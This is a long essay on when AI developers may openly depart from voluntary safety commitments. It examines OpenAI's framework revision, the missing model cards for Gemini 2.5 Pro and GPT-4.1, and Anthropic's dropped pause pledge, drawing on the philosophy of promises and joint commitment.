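# When AI developers may openly depart from voluntary safety commitments

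## Voluntary safety commitments and the ways of departing from them

A voluntary safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to follow a safety rule that no law required at the time. Since 2023 most leading developers have made such commitments, some individually and some jointly. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, report the results and guard the models against theft. Several developers have since declined, loosened or dropped some of these rules, in a number of cases openly.

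Open deviation means not following a voluntary safety norm while saying so publicly and giving reasons. OpenAI did this on 15 April 2025, when it changed its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it tests models for catastrophic dangers. Until then, it had checked whether a model could persuade or manipulate people on a large scale. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would stop running that check before release and would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring instead. OpenAI also wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It had published the old rule voluntarily, and it published the new one too. The change raises the questions of whether OpenAI was free to make it when other people may have relied on the old text, whether a rival's conduct can be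 a good reason, and whether other developers now have less reason to keep their own rules.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review that about 30 countries advise on, counted at least 12 companies with such a policy by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year.

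Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. People who disagree about how near the danger is can still agree on such a rule, because someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects the rule to require little beyond some tests.

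The primer works through one example, help with chemical and biological weapons. The developer first sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In this example, a model crosses the threshold if its conversational advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Companies word the threshold differently. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI's version in its comparison of company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under that version, a model crosses the threshold if it could give a "novice", someone with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

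The developer then evaluates the model. Ideally it would give the model to people with no special expertise, set them the task, and compare them with a control group working without it. Nobody can run that experiment, because success would mean a released weapon. Testers instead use laboratory exercises with a harmless stand-in or, far more often, questions about biology and chemistry that are easier than the real task. A model that cannot answer these questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but one that answers them well may or may not be dangerous, so the developer can no longer rule the danger out. Testers can also fail to draw out everything a model can do. For both reasons, some companies leave a buffer and apply the safeguards when results suggest that the model is near the threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did something like this in 2025. Bengio and colleagues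 report that each company added protections to new models because its tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

In the primer's example, the safeguards must reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the dangerous advice, which the developer can check by having a team of testers try to extract it. They must also make it very unlikely that a terrorist group will steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse.

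Under the pause pledge, a developer does not release or even store a model until the safeguards are ready, which in practice probably means halting development at the first warning signs. This pledge is expensive to keep, and companies word it carefully. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework said the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", so a pause was one of two options. Of the 12 frameworks that METR compared, nine set conditions for halting release, eight set conditions for halting development, and all 12 provided for their own revision.

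Much of the wording leaves room for judgment. OpenAI promises that safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" a risk but gives no numerical threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that the field has no clear method for setting an acceptable level of risk or for linking capabilities to it. An outsider who suspects that a company has departed from its framework may therefore be unable to say what would count as a violation.

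### Promises made alone, with rivals and at a government's invitation

A company can change its own safety framework without asking anyone, but it has less freedom over a commitment it made with others. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company made the same promises as its rivals, and none can change the text for the rest. In a third arrangement, a public authority proposes a code and invites companies to sign it, as with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In a more recent example of government involvement, President Trump and the heads of the largest US AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety commitments in September 2026, according to *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, a Slovenian news report by 24ur.

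The arrangements overlap. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, so a signatory that scrapped its framework would be changing its own policy and also breaking a promise to its co-signatories. Commitments can also be spoken. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish report from October 2026, covers a parliamentary hearing at which Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw a model if British security agencies or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced convincing evidence that it was dangerous. OpenAI's representative gave a similar assurance. Both added that their companies do not always control a model that another firm hosts, which is in effect an exception to the promise.

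A commitment that began as voluntary can later become a legal requirement. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that a few jurisdictions were turning such practices into law, but that most AI risk management was still voluntary.

### Eight ways of departing

Developers can depart from voluntary safety commitments in several ways, and a reason that excuses one may not excuse another. The table gives a test for each kind of departure.

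| Departure | Test |
|---|---|
| Refusal to join | The developer never accepted the rule and has made that known. |
| Partial signature | The developer accepted some parts and named the parts it left out. |
| Revision before the rule applies | The developer changed the text while none of its models had triggered the old version. |
| Use of an escape clause | The text in force already contained the exception, and the developer can show that the condition for it has come true. |
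| Exit | The developer withdrew from the whole commitment as of a stated date. |
| Admitted breach | The rule applied, the developer did not follow it, and the developer acknowledges both facts. |
| Reinterpretation | The developer acknowledges what it did but denies that the rule covered it. |
| Covert deviation | The developer did not follow the rule and let others go on believing that it had. |

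A company that refuses to join a voluntary commitment, as Meta did when it declined to sign the EU code, breaks no promise. It may still depart from a shared norm, which is a rule that developers follow partly because they expect other developers to follow it and think the others expect the same of them. The same is true of a company that signs only part of a commitment, for the parts it leaves out. If that company lets people assume it signed everything, it is acting covertly.

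Revision is harder to judge. Every framework in METR's comparison provides for updates, so a new text is not in itself a breach, and much depends on when the company makes the change. A company that moves a threshold while its models are far below it gives up a future constraint, whereas one that does so after its own tests have come back close to the threshold escapes a present one. Outsiders seldom see the results early enough to know which has happened.

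The content of a revision can also mislead. Under OpenAI's old framework, the company could release only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk. Under the 2025 text, it may release a model with "high" capability once safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Part of this apparent loosening comes from a change in what the company counts, because the old score already took safeguards into account. OpenAI also ended persuasion testing, which is a clearer loosening, although one outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that it was reasonable because that risk is hard to evaluate before release.

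OpenAI's sentence about rivals is a competitor clause, an escape clause triggered by other developers' conduct. OpenAI revised its commitment by adding the clause. Invoking it would be a separate step that required OpenAI to show that a particular rival had released a particular system without comparable safeguards. A company that relies on an escape clause complies with the wording of its commitment only if the clause's conditions have been met.

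Revising a policy can also obscure the exit from a commitment within it. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and kept a framework under the same name, but gave up its earlier pause pledge.

Reinterpretations are the hardest cases to classify, because some of them are correct. Every rule has a limited scope, and a developer does nothing wrong by pointing that out. It helps to ask whether the developer stated its reading before the awkward case came up, and whether the reading fits the rule's wording and purpose. Advertising can also help, since a company that calls a model minor when a safety report is due and a breakthrough when it is looking for customers is not applying its reading consistently.

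### What makes a departure public

How open a deviation is depends partly on whom the developer tells. The relevant audience is everyone with reason to rely on the commitment. For a company's own framework, that includes its users and the wider public, and for a joint commitment it also includes the other signatories and the governments involved. Under the Seoul text, companies are to share with their home government the details that are too sensitive to publish. A developer that does so has not deceived that government, but confidential notice falls short of openness because the public still does not know. A developer that confirms a deviation only after journalists uncover it has not been open either, or has at most made a late admission.

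Disclosing a departure before a model's release is more useful than disclosing it afterwards, because a government can still ask to test the model and a customer can still wait. After the release, they can only assign blame. However, advance notice cannot be required for a departure to count as public, because that would exclude every breach a developer admits afterwards.

The developer also has to explain why it is departing from the commitment. An assurance that testing was "rigorous" does not explain why a promised report is missing. Even a clear disclosure can leave the reason open, as events in autumn 2026 show. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI wrote in September that Anthropic had made clear, on releasing its model Mythos 5.1, that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI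 models, minister says* mentions reports from the same month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Without a stated reason, an outsider cannot tell whether a company made its own choice or was complying with such a request.

Finally, departures differ in how clearly companies disclose them. OpenAI published its whole revised framework in April 2025, and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a think tank in Washington, told Goldman and Kahn that it was useful for companies to share their thinking like this. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also welcomed the update, but he wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models that a developer has adapted with further training).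 Both can be right, because a company can publish a new policy in full without saying what it removed from the old one.

A departure is public when the developer itself states which rule it is not following, for which model, and why. The statement must appear where the people who rely on the rule will see it, and it must be detailed enough that an outsider could disprove the reasons if they were false.

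### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card (also called a system card), the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found. In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) traced the duty to report to promises Google made at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code later that year, and in Seoul. The White House promise applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as quoted in Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*. Google's own announcement that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" put the model in that category.

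On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow when the model went into full production. Days earlier, however, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, according to TIME. The card came out 22 days after the release and was six pages long by Fortune's count, eight by TIME's. On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version that contained results from specific evaluations. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that the company called any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate".

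In August, some 60 British parliamentarians publicly disagreed by signing the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by the campaign group PauseAI UK. They called the release a breach of trust and rejected the "experimental" label because, they argued, a developer has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it. They asked the company to adopt that definition of deployment, set a timetable for future safety reports, and name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. A Google spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that AISI and others checked its models, including Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The company also told TIME that AISI had received the model only after its release.

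Google has a defence based on the text of the commitments. The passages its critics quote set no deadline for a report, and Google did publish one. The Seoul wording asks for independent evaluators only "as appropriate". But the same commitments call for testing before deployment, which does set a deadline. Google's defence therefore depends on whether an "experimental" release counts as a deployment, and its interpretation does poorly on the tests above. Google offered that interpretation nine days after the release, in reply to a journalist, while promoting the same product to the general public as its most intelligent model.

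So the late card was a weak reinterpretation. It was not an open deviation, because Google never acknowledged departing from anything, and it was not covert, because everyone could see that the card was missing. Google's handling of outside testing comes closer to covert. In April Google did not answer when asked whether it had given the model to government testers, and the public learned only in August that AISI had received it after the launch. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests. Google maintained that it had run them beforehand. Without the card, outsiders had no document for three weeks that could help them judge which account was right.

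In December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to work more closely with AISI on safety research, the UK government announced in *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*. Joint research is welcome, but the lawmakers had asked for a timetable for reports.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card on 14 April 2025, the day before it revised its framework, and at first offered the model only to software developers. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a system card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). In the same week, OpenAI published a system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, reporting that neither reached the "high" threshold for biological and chemical, cyber or self-improvement risks. OpenAI thus continued to publish system cards but claimed that the practice did not cover GPT-4.1.

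The wording of the White House promise supports OpenAI's side of this argument, because the promise covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier. OpenAI's own reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, and if Google's claims about Gemini 2.5 Pro were right, a competitor had already advanced the frontier further. OpenAI therefore did not break the promise by issuing no report on GPT-4.1. It did depart from its own custom, since it normally published a system card with its releases and people had come to expect one.

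The case against OpenAI rests on the purpose of such reports, which is to let outsiders judge a model's risks. The company advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model whose safety evaluation had found some risks, all below the level that would have blocked its release. Kahn and Nolan point out that without a report, nobody outside the company could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. A model can also lag behind the frontier in ability and still behave worse than its predecessor. CyberScoop describes a test by the security firm SplxAI, with more than 1,000 simulated cases, in which GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray off topic and permit deliberate misuse. This is one firm's result from ordinary chatbot settings, and it has no bearing on weapons or other catastrophic risks. But it does suggest that classifying a model as "not frontier" is a poor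 substitute for testing its safety. Bogen went further, complaining that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse for not publishing evaluations.

OpenAI did much better than Google on publicity. It told the press within a day of the launch that no card would come, and it gave a reason that anyone could compare with public benchmarks. But it had not set down before the launch which models get a card, so outsiders could not check GPT-4.1 against a rule and had only the company's word that the model did not need one. *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, a TechCrunch report, records a further argument the company made in May, when it brought the model to ChatGPT, that GPT-4.1 added no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) or ways of interacting with the model. That is a different criterion from rank on a benchmark, and a model could meet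 one and fail the other.

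## What a company's own pledge binds it to

OpenAI had never promised a system card for GPT-4.1, so critics could complain only that it had led people to expect one. Anthropic, however, pledged in writing in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It kept that pledge through three revisions of its safety framework before dropping it in February 2026. Whether dropping it broke a promise depends on what kind of statement the pledge was and on who, if anyone, had a right to rely on it.

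### Intentions, vows and promises

A statement of intention tells people what the speaker plans to do. Someone who says she will probably drive to the coast on Saturday can stay at home without wronging anybody. A vow is firmer, because the person making it resolves not to reconsider whenever keeping it becomes inconvenient. But a man who vows to give up drinking gives nobody else a claim on him, so nobody can release him from the vow. A promise is made to another person. If a woman promises her neighbour a lift to hospital and he accepts, he gains a right to the lift, and only he can release her.

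Safety frameworks mix all of these, often under the single word "will". A pledge on a website looks most like a vow, since it addresses nobody in particular and nobody formally accepts it. It can become a promise if a job applicant asks whether the company means it, a manager repeats the pledge in reply, and the applicant takes the job because of that answer.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right. This would answer the doubt that a company can promise anything when only its staff can speak or intend. Part of their case is a problem with majority voting. Suppose three directors agree to pause if a model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate. The first thinks both conditions are met. The second thinks the model is dangerous but the safeguards are adequate, and the third thinks the safeguards are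 inadequate but the model is harmless. A majority then believes each condition is met, yet a majority votes against pausing. A board that settled each question by majority vote would contradict itself. To be consistent, it must sometimes adopt a position that most of its members reject, and that position is the company's rather than theirs.

List and Pettit hold a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake and controls what it does. A developer with a board and a written procedure for adopting safety rules easily meets these conditions. The procedure also helps to distinguish the company's commitments, such as a policy its board has approved, from statements that may commit only the speaker, such as a researcher's remark at a party.

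### Scanlon's three principles

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon treats breaking a promise as one of several ways to wrong people by leading them to expect something. Three of his principles are relevant to a company's pledges.

The principle of due care requires people to take care not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations about what they will do, if they have good reason to believe that others would suffer significant loss by relying on those expectations.

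The principle of loss prevention applies when a person has led someone, intentionally or through negligence, to expect a course of action, and has good reason to believe that the other will lose significantly if it does not happen. The person must then take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. They can do what they led the other to expect, but a timely warning or compensation may be enough.

The principle of fidelity requires more, but only under stricter conditions. A must have voluntarily and intentionally led B to expect that A will do something unless B agrees otherwise. A must also know that B wants this assurance, act in order to give it, and have good reason to think B has been assured. Both must know all of this about each other. A then has to do the thing unless B agrees otherwise or A has some special justification. A warning is no longer enough, because B wanted the thing itself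 and not just protection from loss.

Suppose a baker keeps telling customers that he will stay open all winter, and he knows that a café owner across the road is about to sell her oven because of what he says. If he has doubts about the winter, due care requires him to stop talking as though it were certain. If he decides to close, loss prevention requires him to tell her before she sells the oven, or to help her afterwards. He has these duties even though he never promised her anything. If she had asked him and he had told her she could count on it, he would have to stay open unless she released him.

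A company therefore cannot escape blame merely by showing that it never made a promise. But Scanlon's account limits who can complain, because each principle depends on an expectation that somebody formed. In Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of reactions to Anthropic's change, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever given the policy the slightest credence. Under Scanlon's principles, Yudkowsky has no complaint against Anthropic, because he formed no such expectation. By contrast, the philosopher David Owens argues in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012) that a promise gives its recipient authority over what the promisor does, whether or not the recipient expects the promisor to keep it. On that view, someone who accepts a promise without believing it can still complain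 when it is broken.

### What Anthropic pledged

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied each level to what Anthropic's models could do. In a sentence that later caused trouble, Anthropic wrote that if its models outran its safeguards, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The wording was still strong in May 2025, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

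Anthropic also reserved the right to amend its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the text contained an escape clause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research institute GovAI, the 2023 clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the clause in the policy's second version to let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all the policy's commitments had been conditional in principle.

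Anthropic used its right to amend several times before 2026. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six in October 2024. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. Some of these changes loosened the policy, but none removed the pause pledge. Anthropic described the 2024 revision as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

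### Version 3.0 and after

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of other developers from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic commits to maintaining its ASL-3 protections, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, and keeping a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". Its recommendations for the industry include protecting model weights from theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic will argue for these recommendations but does not promise to meet them alone.

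Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and argued in the policy itself that a developer who paused alone could leave the world less safe. Another reason it gave was that the pledge's capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, since quick tests of biological knowledge could no longer rule out danger but did not prove it either. Williams and Freund report a related worry that, because crossing a threshold could force a pause, the policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

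They also point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and changed only the starting point for future ones. Under the old policy, the company started with demanding safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with more modest ones and will go further if others do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic still has two conditional pledges to pause, both for models it calls "highly capable". Under the first, if it has built or is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This pledge lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument,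 it will delay as needed until it reduces risk at least as much as they do.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, it added that it might consider pausing in other circumstances too. Version 3.2 let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In version 3.3, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, effective 8 July, it changed the automated AI research threshold, which a model must cross to count as highly capable. Anthropic explained that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other factors kept the overall pace of progress constant or falling.

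On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met that threshold, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The company based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest released model had not reached the threshold. METR, which had access to non-public data, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) five days before the filing. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

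These events make the loss of the pause pledge look less remote than it did in February. According to Williams and Freund, the research threshold in version 3.0 used the same measure as the old policy's highest research threshold, which carried the heaviest safeguards. Under the old text, Anthropic might have had to decide before the end of the year whether to pause. That is far from certain, because it has since reworded the threshold and had never fully defined the safeguards for the higher levels. But the possibility was foreseeable in February, when Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing thresholds of this kind within two years.

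### Whether the change broke a promise

Critics argue that Anthropic reassured people by deliberately leading them to expect a pause if safeguards fell short, that people relied on this, and that Anthropic then withdrew the pledge without their consent. Nobody disputes the withdrawal, but some people have objected to the rest of the argument.

There is good evidence, beyond the text itself, that the company raised the expectation. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. He says some also told him they were ready to pause if they could not secure their models against state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz reproduces a written exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, rebuked a critic for doubting the policy and told him that the conditions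 for pausing "are very clear". Hubinger has since replied that he was describing the conditions the policy set, not claiming that they would never change. His words can be read that way, but the critic wanted to know when Anthropic would actually pause, and an answer about the current text would have told him little unless the text was going to last.

People who support the change concede much of this. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, considers Hubinger's comment a poor example, but grants that the early text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He counts himself among those who acted poorly. Williams and Freund, who favour version 3.0 on balance, write that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pledge and failed to correct it. Karnofsky agrees that the impression was easy to form and that the company was responsible for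 it. In defence, he says that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might relax key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He also says he had expected a first attempt at a new kind of policy to change a great deal.

It is less clear whom Anthropic meant to reassure. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, accused the company and its staff of using the pledge to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to adopt strict regulation. Thomas replied that the policy played some role in recruitment, though he thought earlier talk about not advancing the frontier of AI had mattered more. He disputed the charge about regulation because he thought the early policy was meant to make binding if-then rules more likely. Recruits come closest to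 meeting Scanlon's conditions for fidelity, because they are identifiable people who wanted an assurance before deciding whether to join, and the company had a reason to give them one. The general public does not meet those conditions, because Anthropic could not know what each reader wanted from the policy or whether the reader felt assured.

The public record is weakest on whether people relied on these commitments. Karnofsky has said that there is probably some truth in the claims that they did, but that he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom and who made important plans as a result. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier, and says that the scaling policy later replaced that assurance as the argument for trusting the company. His account is evidence of what he was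 told, but it does not establish that he gave anything up because he believed it. Habryka stresses that the employees gained social acceptance for working at a company that was racing to build powerful AI. That may show that the assurance worked, but it does not show that the people who heard it lost anything.

Karnofsky's request for specifics needs a different answer under each of Scanlon's principles. The duty to prevent loss depends on what people stood to lose, so a critic who invokes it must point to somebody who took a job, turned one down or supported a policy because of the pledge. Fidelity does not require a loss, so a recruit who asked for an assurance and received it has a claim even if the job worked out well, but somebody entitled to speak for the company must have given that assurance in a conversation. Such conversations leave few records, so the shortage of examples is not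 strong evidence that they never took place.

Anthropic's failure of due care is much easier to establish than a broken promise. It knew, or should have known, that its staff were presenting the policy as firmer than it was to people making serious decisions. It had a duty to correct those statements even if it had not authorised them. Whether it also broke promises, as Mowshowitz maintains, depends on what it told particular people, which cannot be determined from a published policy.

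### Whether a right to revise empties a commitment

Habryka also objects that if Anthropic's leaders could rewrite the policy whenever they stopped agreeing with it, a pause always depended on their still wanting one. Thomas Hobbes made the same point about rulers and their own laws in *Leviathan* (1651), writing that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound".

The objection holds for one kind of pledge. Suppose a developer promises to pause if its safeguards are not ready, but reserves the right to change this rule at any time without telling anyone. It can then drop the rule as soon as the rule would apply, so outsiders learn from the pledge only what the developer intends today.

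A pledge can bind a developer even if the developer can later change it. Suppose the developer must publish the new text of a rule, with its reasons, 60 days before the change takes effect, and cannot apply the change to a model that has already crossed a threshold. The developer can still escape the rule eventually, so the pledge guarantees less than an irrevocable one would. But the developer must comply until the notice expires, which gives employees time to object or leave and governments time to respond.

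Courts in the United States have drawn a similar line in disputes over employers' arbitration schemes, in which both sides agree to take complaints to a private arbitrator. In 2002 the Supreme Court of Texas upheld a scheme that Halliburton could amend, partly because the company had to give ten days' notice before ending it and could not apply amendments to disputes it already knew about. In 2012 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a scheme run by the gym chain 24 Hour Fitness, whose promise it considered illusory because the company could change the terms retroactively. Voluntary safety commitments are not contracts of this kind, but they too should be judged by whether the developer can get out of them after the situation they were meant for has arisen.

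Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy lies between the two imagined pledges. Under the current text, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record what changed. Karnofsky has objected to the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy at will, since he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and it took a year of work. A slow internal process makes hasty changes less likely, but outsiders cannot appeal to it. The formal procedure requires no advance notice and does not stop the company from moving a threshold when a model is close to it.

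Anthropic announced version 3.0 in February 2026, on the day the text took effect, so the public had no warning of the change. But Anthropic had not yet declared any of the higher thresholds crossed, so it gave months of warning that it would no longer be bound to pause at them. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for this because he thinks officially dropping a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later, and is especially better than quietly rewriting it just before a release.

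Even so, Anthropic could have warned people sooner. Thomas says that early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff in January 2025. Four months later the company published version 2.2, which still opened with the "public commitment" not to train or deploy. The discussion does not show that Anthropic had already decided on a replacement, and Mowshowitz understands that the board approved the change only shortly before its release. A company can reasonably keep a rule while debating its future, but under the principle of due care it should tell the people who rely on the rule, at least in general terms, that it is reconsidering it.

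### What a company owes when it changes course

Even if Anthropic was right to drop the pledge, it may still owe something for having dropped it. The British philosopher W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that breaking a promise to relieve another person's distress may be right, but the duty to keep the promise remains. The promise-breaker then has a further duty to make things up to the person who received the promise.

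Habryka thinks that Anthropic's old policy was unworkable given the company's aims, so abandoning it was correct, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word. Mowshowitz adds that almost no critic wants Anthropic to carry out a senseless pause merely because it once promised to. Arguing that version 3.0 is the better policy therefore does not answer the complaint about how Anthropic arrived at it.

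Karnofsky worries about such complaints because companies will be afraid to admit mistakes and will cling to bad rules if outsiders treat every loosening as dishonourable. He would rather people judged each revision on its merits, without a presumption against it. Mowshowitz answers that public anger was the only thing enforcing the pledge. Both concerns are reasonable, and the disagreement narrows if a company may change a commitment but has to explain the change and repair any harm it causes. Those obligations would make a commitment more than a plan, and if they are moderate, the company could still change a rule that was a mistake.

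The least demanding requirement is acknowledgement, which means the company admits that it had made a commitment and has given it up, not merely updated it. Anthropic has done this unevenly. In the introduction to its new policy, it states that the old one committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever others did, and that the new approach is a change. Yet its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". Its announcement called the policy a "living document", a phrase that could describe either a small correction or the removal of the central pledge. Thomas and Karnofsky were franker about the company's responsibility for the false impression than the company was in its announcement.

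Advance notice of a change matters most to people who have yet to act on the pledge, such as an engineer weighing a job offer or an official deciding whether voluntary commitments make a law unnecessary. The company has to try to make amends to those who have already acted on it. For instance, it could let employees who joined because of the pledge leave on good terms. If its representatives made statements to legislators citing the pledge, it could go back to those legislators and correct those statements.

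In place of its promise to stop, Anthropic mainly offers everyone else more information about its risks. Part of that offer has materialised. In its November review, METR publicly disagreed with the company about an important threshold, which is the kind of scrutiny the new policy was supposed to invite. Anthropic's archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, preserves the original wording of goals the company has finished or meaningfully changed. One entry concerns an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The company says it completed this method in October 2026, almost three months before the target date.

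The substitute also has weaknesses. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. They also doubt that a report in which Anthropic conceded unacceptable risk but justified a release would cause nearly as much alarm as an actual pause. And Anthropic can revise the new arrangements as it revised the old. In July it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive fully unredacted Risk Reports and instead required that at least 200 employees receive them. It published the change and explained that it needed to contain highly sensitive information as the company grows.

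Anthropic has also lost trust over the change, and publishing documents alone cannot restore it. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that in October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed version 3.0 among decisions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. Habryka and Mowshowitz want the company to stop using "commitment" for anything it feels free to abandon, and to write instead that it is "intending" to do it. Thomas proposed "committed to under this policy", which Mowshowitz rejected.

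Thomas's phrase is accurate for duties such as publishing Risk Reports, which Anthropic must carry out as long as the text requires them. It is less accurate for the two surviving pledges to delay highly capable models. Readers may take those pledges as assurances about the future, as they took the old one, and after the filing of 10 November they have a practical reason to ask about them. If Anthropic would be willing to drop these pledges too when they become burdensome, due care requires it to tell readers now.

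## Commitments that developers make together

Anthropic could drop its pause pledge with its own board's approval and without its rivals' agreement. But it has also signed safety commitments alongside other developers, in 2023, 2024 and September 2026. If signing with others creates an obligation to them, a company cannot end that obligation by rewriting its own policy, even openly. Philosophers disagree about when people who act together owe each other anything, and the three texts differ on what the signatories did.

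### Joint commitment

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert begins with two people out for a walk together. If one turns for home without a word, the other is entitled to call after him and ask what he is doing. Someone who happened to be walking beside a stranger at the same speed would not be entitled to do that.

In *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006), Gilbert explains the difference with the idea of joint commitment. People form a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others to doing something as a body, and all of them know that everyone has done so. They all become bound at once, when the last person expresses readiness.

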